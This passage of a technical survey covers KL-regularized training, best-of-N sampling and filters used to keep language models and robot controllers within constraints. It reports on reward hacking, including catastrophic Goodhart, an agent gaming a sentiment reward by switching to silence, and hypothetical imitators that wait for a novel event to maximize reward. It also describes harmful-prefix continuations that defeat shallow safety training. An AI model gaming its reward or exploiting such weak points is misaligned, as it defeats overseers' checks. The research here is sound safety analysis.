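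log( 1/(1 − w) ) + a term that doesn't depend on w.

This loss falls as w falls, so training removes the old behavior completely, even if the network already represents both kinds of behavior perfectly. Minimizing KL(π ‖ target), with a target that contains both kinds in the right proportions, gives w = α. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan also prove that if the two kinds overlap slightly, learning the new one barely distorts the old one, and the distortion shrinks exponentially as they move further apart.

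Their comparison of the two directions of the KL divergence also changes the target. By their formulas, minimizing KL(target ‖ π) also gives w = α when the target includes the old behavior. Their result on replay, which mixes old examples into the training data, is consistent with this. If 20% of the examples are old, the best fit keeps w at 20%. Supervised training on filtered samples from the frozen model therefore doesn't have to cause forgetting, because those samples still contain most of its old behavior. Training on a small set of new, handwritten compliant answers is riskier.

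In KL-regularized reinforcement learning, replay doesn't change the optimum, but it ensures that each small batch contains some old behavior. The optimum depends on the reference policy. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan show that a method trained toward a tilt of a frozen reference can keep an old behavior only to the extent that the reference still has it.

Their model leaves out prompts. Training applies the KL penalty only on the training prompts, so a chatbot trained on customer complaints could change its answers to cooking questions without penalty.

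### Adding a cost limit to a trained controller

In *PREFINE*, Verma, Kulur and colleagues (2026) adapted DPO to robot controllers that perform well but take unsafe actions. They started with a controller trained to imitate high-reward runs regardless of safety, then fine-tuned it on 100 preferred runs with high reward and low safety cost, and 20 dispreferred runs with high cost. Fine-tuning had no access to the cost values or the simulator.

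DPO needs two actions for the same state, but recorded runs rarely pass through exactly the same state twice. Verma and colleagues therefore sample the second action from the current policy. The recorded action counts as better than the sampled one if the run was safe, and worse if it was unsafe. These labels are often wrong because the policy's own action may be just as safe as the recorded one. By their measure, 38% of the comparisons for a two-legged walker and 62% for a simulated cheetah were still contradictory late in training.

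The loss also includes an imitation term that raises the probability of actions from the safe runs. DPO only constrains differences between log-ratios, so without this term the policy can move toward actions that appear in neither set. When Verma and colleagues removed it, costs fell further but reward dropped sharply within the first 10,000 training steps.

They tested the method on 12 tasks, with costs scaled so that 1 is the limit. The table shows five of them.

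| Task | Reward before | Reward after | Cost before | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot running | 0.93 | 0.93 | 8.04 | 0.13 |
| Two-legged walker | 0.93 | 0.75 | 9.81 | 0.03 |
| Point robot reaching a goal | 0.64 | 0.40 | 2.82 | 0.24 |
| Ball running | 0.95 | 0.41 | 3.88 | 0.41 |
| Car driving in a circle | 0.97 | 0.54 | 4.58 | 1.23 |

The average cost was within the limit on 11 of the 12 tasks. Imitating only the safe runs kept it within the limit on six. For the walker, training took about 1.5 hours, compared with more than 10 for two methods that estimate costs or match distributions.

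Average reward across the 12 tasks fell from 0.87 to 0.65, and reward fell by more than a quarter on six of them, so the results don't support Verma and colleagues' claim that the method maintains the original performance. Part of this loss may be unavoidable if going fast makes a run unsafe. The method quickly reduces average cost using few unsafe examples, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular run is safe.

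### Most of the change can be in the first few tokens

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) compared safety-trained chat models with their base models on answers to harmful requests. The divergence per token was much larger in the first few tokens than later. Starting a base model's answer with a standard refusal phrase made the model nearly as safe as the chat model. Starting a chat model's answer with a few words of a harmful response often led the model to continue that response.

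The tilted distribution would also change most at the start. Once a response has begun as a refusal, nearly every continuation satisfies the constraint, so the exact next-token rule leaves the reference's probabilities almost unchanged. After a harmful opening, however, the exact rule would strongly favor tokens that turn the response back into a refusal. A model trained on its own samples gets little training in this, because it almost never writes such an opening. A filter on complete responses doesn't have this weakness, because it checks the whole response, however it began.

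### A separate layer or new weights

| | Separate layer on a frozen model | New weights |
|---|---|---|
| Compute per response | Several drafts, or extra estimates at each token | One ordinary draft |
| Changing the rule | Edit the checker or retrain a small network | Train again and repeat all tests |
| Auditing | The system can log each rejected draft and the rule it broke | Developers have to infer the effect from samples |
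| If someone copies the weights | The constraint stays behind | The constraint goes with them, but further training can remove it |

No trained policy can have a higher average reward than the tilted distribution, which exact reweighting produces, at the same divergence from the reference. Best-of-N roughly approximates this distribution. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Inference-Time Alignment* cites evidence that, at the same divergence, best-of-N outputs beat the unmodified model's about as often as outputs from the best methods do.

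However, best-of-N is practical only at small divergences. Its divergence from the reference is at most log N − (N − 1)/N nats, or about 1.8 nats for 16 drafts. Reaching the 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed for positive stories would take about 60,000 drafts per response. A trained network can diverge that far while generating only one draft per response.

A separate layer is easier to revise than fine-tuned weights. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) cites this flexibility as a main advantage of methods that work during generation, which also avoid the compute that reinforcement learning needs. If a company changes its definition of an insult, it can update the checker the same day. If it fine-tunes instead, it's safer to retrain from the original reference model than from the latest one, because the latest one has already been trained to follow the outdated definition.

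Fine-tuned weights are easier to audit if the developer also keeps the reference model. The log-ratio of the two models' probabilities for a response then shows how much training raised or lowered that probability. It doesn't show why, and it can be large for reasons unrelated to the constraint, such as a change in response length.

Who runs the model determines whether the constraint must be in the weights. A company that serves a chatbot from its own computers controls both the weights and the filter. If it publishes the weights, users can run the model without the filter, and then only a constraint in the weights has any effect.

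Developers can also combine fine-tuning with reweighting. If training raises compliance from 20% to 99%, a filter on the trained model adds almost no compute and catches every violation its checker recognizes. The result is the trained policy conditioned on the constraint, so the filter doesn't undo any other changes training made.

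## Errors in the constraint's score and in the reference policy

Developers often rely on the KL penalty for safety as well as for preserving skills, but each step of the safety argument can fail. The argument is that the reference policy behaves acceptably and a small KL divergence keeps the new policy close to it, so the new policy also behaves acceptably, even if the score has errors.

### How much a rare act can grow

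An acceptable reference policy usually does harmful things rarely, not never. Suppose it commits a harmful act with probability p and the new policy does so with probability q. The divergence of the new policy from the reference is then at least

q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

and it equals this amount if nothing else changes. Solving for q gives the highest rate that a limit on the divergence permits.

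| Limit on the KL divergence | Act starts at one in a million | Act starts at one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 nats | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| 0.1 nats | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| 1 nat | 9.5% | 5.9% |
| 10 nats | 76% | 52% |

A policy whose KL divergence from the reference is at most 0.1 nats can still make a one-in-a-million act about 12,000 times as common. If the act were a thousand times rarer in the reference, its maximum rate under the new policy would fall only by about half, because the divergence depends on the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities.

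These are worst cases, but they don't require a huge error. If the score overrates the act by 9.4β compared with everything else, the tilted distribution raises the act's probability from one in a million to 1.2%. At β = 0.1, that is an error of 0.94.

Averaging the divergence over prompts hides even more. A policy that commits the act every time on one prompt in 138 and matches the reference on all the others could still have an average of 0.1 nats.

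A limit on the largest ratio of new to old probability is much stricter than a KL limit. Best-of-16 can't make any response more than 16 times as likely, so a one-in-a-million act stays below 16 in a million. A KL limit of 1.8 nats, the most that best-of-16 can diverge, would allow the same act at a rate of 16%.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimize for it. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study an extreme form of this in KL-regularized training. They write the score as the true utility of a response plus an error, and show that the result of training depends on how often the error is extremely large.

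A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reference's scores are heavy-tailed, some policy has an arbitrarily high average score and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. The policy they construct makes extremely high scores slightly more common. For example, if a score exceeds t with probability 1/t³ under the reference, and the new policy raises this probability to 10/t, the average score rises by about 10 or more.

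| Threshold t | Probability under the reference | Probability under the new policy | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1% | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹² | 0.1% | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.001% | 0.0003 |

If the score instead had a light tail, exceeding t with probability e⁻ᵗ, the same change would have a divergence of about 10 nats at every threshold. With a heavy tail, Z is also infinite for every β, so no policy is optimal.

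If true utility is light-tailed, it can hardly rise when the divergence from the reference policy is tiny. The high-scoring policies are then no more useful than the reference. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

If the error and the utility are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, the utility of the KL-regularized optimum provably grows without bound as β falls. This can fail without independence. Suppose utility is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when utility is between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. The error averages zero at every level of utility, but nearly all the highest scores come from mediocre responses with large errors, so selecting for very high scores brings average utility back to zero.

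In 2024, Kwa and colleagues measured the score distributions of two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. Most looked roughly normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, but its scores on 16,000 texts from a chat model showed no sign of a heavy tail. The researchers also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one in 1% of responses would have raised the average score by only about 0.026, at a divergence of 13.35 nats, because the chat model was so unlikely to write it.

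These measurements suggest that the theorem didn't apply to those two models, although the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts. They don't show that the errors were independent of utility, and Kwa and colleagues suspect they weren't, because other researchers had found that optimizing learned rewards eventually lowers quality.

Putting a ceiling on the score rules out catastrophic Goodhart. A checker that scores each response 0 or 1 already has a ceiling, though the limits in the first table still apply. A ceiling can also distort the goal. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent that would ignore huge gains or losses.

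### Limiting large ratios with the Rényi divergence

A reply first posted in April 2026 changes the penalty instead of the score. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, limit the Rényi divergence,

D_α(π ‖ π₀) = 1/(α − 1) · log E[ (π(y)/π₀(y))^(α − 1) ], with y drawn from π and α above 1.

The Rényi divergence of order α approaches the KL divergence as α falls to 1, and a larger α more heavily penalizes large ratios of the new policy's probabilities to the reference policy's. With a limit of 0.1 nats, the probability of an act that the reference policy takes one time in a million can rise to 1.2% under KL, 0.033% at α = 2 and 0.0024% at α = 4.

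Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of heavy tails, a fixed limit on the Rényi divergence also bounds how far the average score can rise. For α = 2, if the limit is D and the scores have standard deviation σ under the reference policy, the average can rise by at most σ√(e^D − 1), which is 0.32σ when D is 0.1 nats. These bounds limit how much the policy can gain from errors in the score, but they don't guarantee that true utility rises.

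The best policy under this limit multiplies the reference probability by (r − t)^(1/(α − 1)) when the score r is above a threshold t, and by zero otherwise. At α = 2, the factor grows linearly with the score above t, instead of exponentially. For a yes-or-no constraint, all compliant responses get the same factor, as they do under KL, so the possible policies are the same. For graded scores, log-ratios are no longer proportional to rewards, so the product formula for combining policies no longer holds.

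To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a small reward model's scores and measured quality with a larger reward model. They made the tails heavy by raising the scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power. Under a KL penalty, measured quality rose and then collapsed. Under a Rényi penalty with α between 2 and 10, it rose and leveled off. The pattern was similar when they trained a model to find token sequences that fool a reward model. But they used β = 1 throughout, and the Rényi divergence is never smaller than the KL divergence, so a higher α also meant a stronger penalty, which may account for part of the improvement.

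### References that only imitate trusted behavior

The safety argument also assumes that the reference is the policy people trust. In practice, people trust certain human behavior, and the reference is a model trained to imitate it. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why this difference matters.

Suppose a human clerk never deletes a customer's records, but a policy trained to imitate the clerk does so 5% of the time. The KL divergence of the clerk from the imitation, which is the direction that imitation training minimizes, is only 0.05 nats. A new policy that copies the imitation exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the clerk, because the new policy sometimes deletes records and the clerk never does.

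More training data would reduce the 5%, but not in situations the data doesn't cover. Cohen and colleagues analyze an ideal imitator that assigns a weight to every computable hypothesis about how the demonstrator acts. The initial weight halves with each extra bit in the program that describes the hypothesis. For each hypothesis, there is another that makes the same predictions until some new event occurs and then predicts actions that maximize reward. Both fit the data equally well until the event, so if the addition takes 20 bits to describe, the reward-maximizing version keeps at least about a millionth of the original hypothesis's weight.

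A reinforcement learning agent can wait for a simple event that has never happened before and then maximize reward, though the demonstrator may never behave this way. The agent's total divergence from the imitator is at most 20 × log 2, or about 14 nats, however long it continues. Collecting more data hardly helps, because new events of this kind keep occurring.

No computer can run this ideal imitator, so Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a real model. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation, with the language model Mixtral as both the reference policy and the student. They rewarded the agent for positive sentiment in the student's replies and limited the total divergence over a 256-token episode to 10 or 20 nats.

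With 20 nats, the agent used most of its budget early to switch to silence. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Mixtral readily continued a pattern of mutual silence once it began. The agent also changed from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, it switched to silence only some of the time. A language model judge preferred the unmodified model's teaching to the 10-nat agent's in 85% of comparisons and to the 20-nat agent's in 89%.

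Empty replies were at least as common in longer episodes with the same total budget, even though the divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend looking at total divergence instead of divergence per token.

The behavior here was harmless, and a better reward for empty replies would probably have prevented it. The experiment shows that a one-time departure from the reference policy can change everything that follows, but it doesn't test the claim that reward-maximizing strategies are generally simple.

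Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis about the demonstrator gives it. Suppose one hypothesis gives two actions probabilities of 99% and 1%, and another gives them 90% and 10%. The imitator uses 90% and 1%, and asks a human for help the remaining 9% of the time. If the true demonstrator is among the plausible hypotheses, a KL limit relative to this imitator is at least as strict as one relative to the demonstrator, so a policy that meets the limit never does anything the demonstrator never does. The proposal has no practical implementation yet, and it needs people to be available to answer requests for help, though these become rarer over time.

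### References that are too confident

A reference policy can also be overconfident in unfamiliar states. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, found this in robot controllers trained to imitate experts. Each controller gives a Gaussian distribution over actions for every state. In states the experts never visited, the distribution's standard deviation shrank toward zero, even though its mean was little more than a guess.

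If the new policy and the reference are Gaussian with the same standard deviation σ and their average actions differ by d, the KL divergence is d²/(2σ²). For d = 0.5, that is 0.5 nats at σ = 0.5 and 1,250 nats at σ = 0.01. When σ is this small, the penalty forces the robot to copy the reference's actions even where they are bad. The training gradients also become very large, which makes learning unstable.

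Rudner and colleagues replaced the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data. After 25 demonstrations and 100,000 training steps, a simulated hand opened a door 90% of the time. The best earlier method needed four times as many steps. To isolate the cause, they gave several references the same average actions and varied only the uncertainty. Training with the Gaussian process reached nearly 100% success, while none of the neural-network estimates got above 20%. Setting a minimum standard deviation didn't solve the problem.

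This remedy helps the robot learn but weakens the safety argument, because a wide reference barely restricts the robot in unfamiliar states, where Cohen and colleagues would have it ask for help. A constraint that has to hold in those states needs a separate check.

### Why more drafts can make the output worse

Errors in the score also affect frozen models. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct and score 1, and nearly all the others are wrong and score 0. One answer in 1,000 is gibberish that the reward model mistakenly scores 2. Best-of-N returns a correct answer only if at least one draft is correct and none is gibberish.

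| Number of drafts | 1 | 8 | 100 | 1,000 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers returned | 50% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.03% |

More drafts make it likelier that a good answer is available, but also likelier that the score's worst mistake is. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that this tradeoff limits the method. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the score on the reference's responses, and let C measure how poorly the reference covers a good policy's responses. With scores between 0 and 1, best-of-N falls short of the good policy by at most about

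C · log(1/ε)/N + ε√N,

ignoring constant factors. The best N gives a shortfall of order ε^(2/3), while the best possible method achieves order ε. For ε = 0.01, those are 0.046 and 0.01, again ignoring constants and C.

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, uses the same reweighting as the Rényi limit at α = 2. It draws a batch to estimate the threshold t, then accepts new drafts with probability proportional to r − t. In the example, a penalty coefficient of 0.5 sets the threshold close to zero, and 99.6% of the answers are correct however many drafts the sampler can use. The exponential tilt reaches 92% at best, because any β small enough to suppress wrong answers also makes gibberish more likely. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a coefficient of 0.1, the linear weights need on the order of 10 drafts, compared with 22,000 for the exponential.

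Huang and colleagues tested both methods with up to 8,192 drafts from Phi-3-Mini, a small language model. The table shows some of the changes in accuracy relative to a single draft.

| Questions | Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school math | OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Grade-school math | ARMO, 7 billion parameters | +13.1% | +12.4% |
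| College-level math and chemistry | Gemma, 2 billion parameters | +7.6% | +14.3% |
| Competition math | ARMO, 7 billion parameters | +21.7% | +26.7% |

Many of the differences were within the margin of error. The comparison also favored the new method, because Huang and colleagues used its best coefficient but didn't tune N for best-of-N. Their theory predicts that best-of-N with a well-tuned N does nearly as well when answers are either right or wrong.

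In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (March 2026) judge best-of-N more favorably because they measure win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the new response to one from the reference policy. They define the score's error as how often it ranks two responses in the wrong order. By these measures, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, while InferenceTimePessimism can do much worse. Setting N too high still lowers the win rate.

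The fix is to draw N responses and pick one at random from the 1/M with the highest scores. In the example, picking from the top half (M = 2) gives 99.8% correct answers for any large N. This rule also never makes a response more than M times as likely as before, so it limits rare acts much better than a KL limit does.

The choice between average reward and win rate depends on the constraint. A dangerous response and a dull one each count as one lost comparison under win rate, so win rate is a reasonable measure for style but a poor one for rare, serious harm.

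*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, from May 2026, also adjusts how much weight the reference gets. It uses weights of the form π₀(y)^a · exp(b · r(y)), where b plays the role of 1/β. An exponent a above 1 favors responses that are likely under the reference, which helps if the score's worst errors are on unlikely ones. A negative b reverses the score, which helps if the score tends to rank worse responses higher. The method samples responses to a few prompts, obtains their true rewards, and finds the a and b that give the highest average true reward.

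Combining several models or reward models in the same way helps much less if they make the same mistakes. In a simplified case with yes-or-no questions, ten equally good models whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are only as useful as 1.8 independent ones. Tempering also has a drawback for someone who wants to preserve existing behavior, because any a other than 1 changes the proportions among equally compliant responses. The calibration can't correct an error that never appears in its samples.

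### Setting the strength from a stated risk

A developer may prefer to state an acceptable risk and calculate how strict the selection must be. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, June 2026) does this for false statements. Another language model rates its confidence in each claim in a response, and the product of these ratings is the response's score. The sampler conditions the original model on a score of at least τ. Raising τ makes the selection stricter and increases the divergence from the original model.

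To choose τ, the developer collects prompts, draws several responses to each from the unmodified model, and labels which ones contain false claims. For each possible τ, the method estimates the average loss among the responses that would pass. It then picks the lowest τ at which this average, plus a correction for the limited data, stays within the target. The average can briefly rise as τ increases, because a stricter threshold may discard a correct response and leave a false one. The method therefore uses an upper estimate that never rises.

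Because some prompts have no response that passes, Emmenegger and colleagues add abstaining as an option. It has a small fixed probability before selection and counts as zero loss. In tests on biographies and math problems, the method met its targets and produced more useful answers than an earlier method that deletes doubtful claims from finished responses.

The guarantee holds even if the confidence ratings are poor, though poor ratings lead to more abstentions. It holds on average over prompts, calibration data and random draws, so a 10% target permits a system that is always wrong on one of ten equally common kinds of question and always right on the rest. New prompts must also come from the same source as the calibration prompts, so the guarantee doesn't cover users who search for weaknesses. It applies to choosing from a limited batch of drafts plus the option to abstain. For the exact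 conditioned distribution, it holds only as the number of calibration samples goes to infinity.

The number of calibration prompts also limits how low a risk the method can certify. In an idealized version of the rule, the correction is 1/(b(n + 1)), where n is the number of calibration prompts and b is the initial probability of abstaining. With b = 5%, a 10% target requires at least 199 prompts, even if no response contains an error. A one-in-a-million target would require about 20 million prompts.
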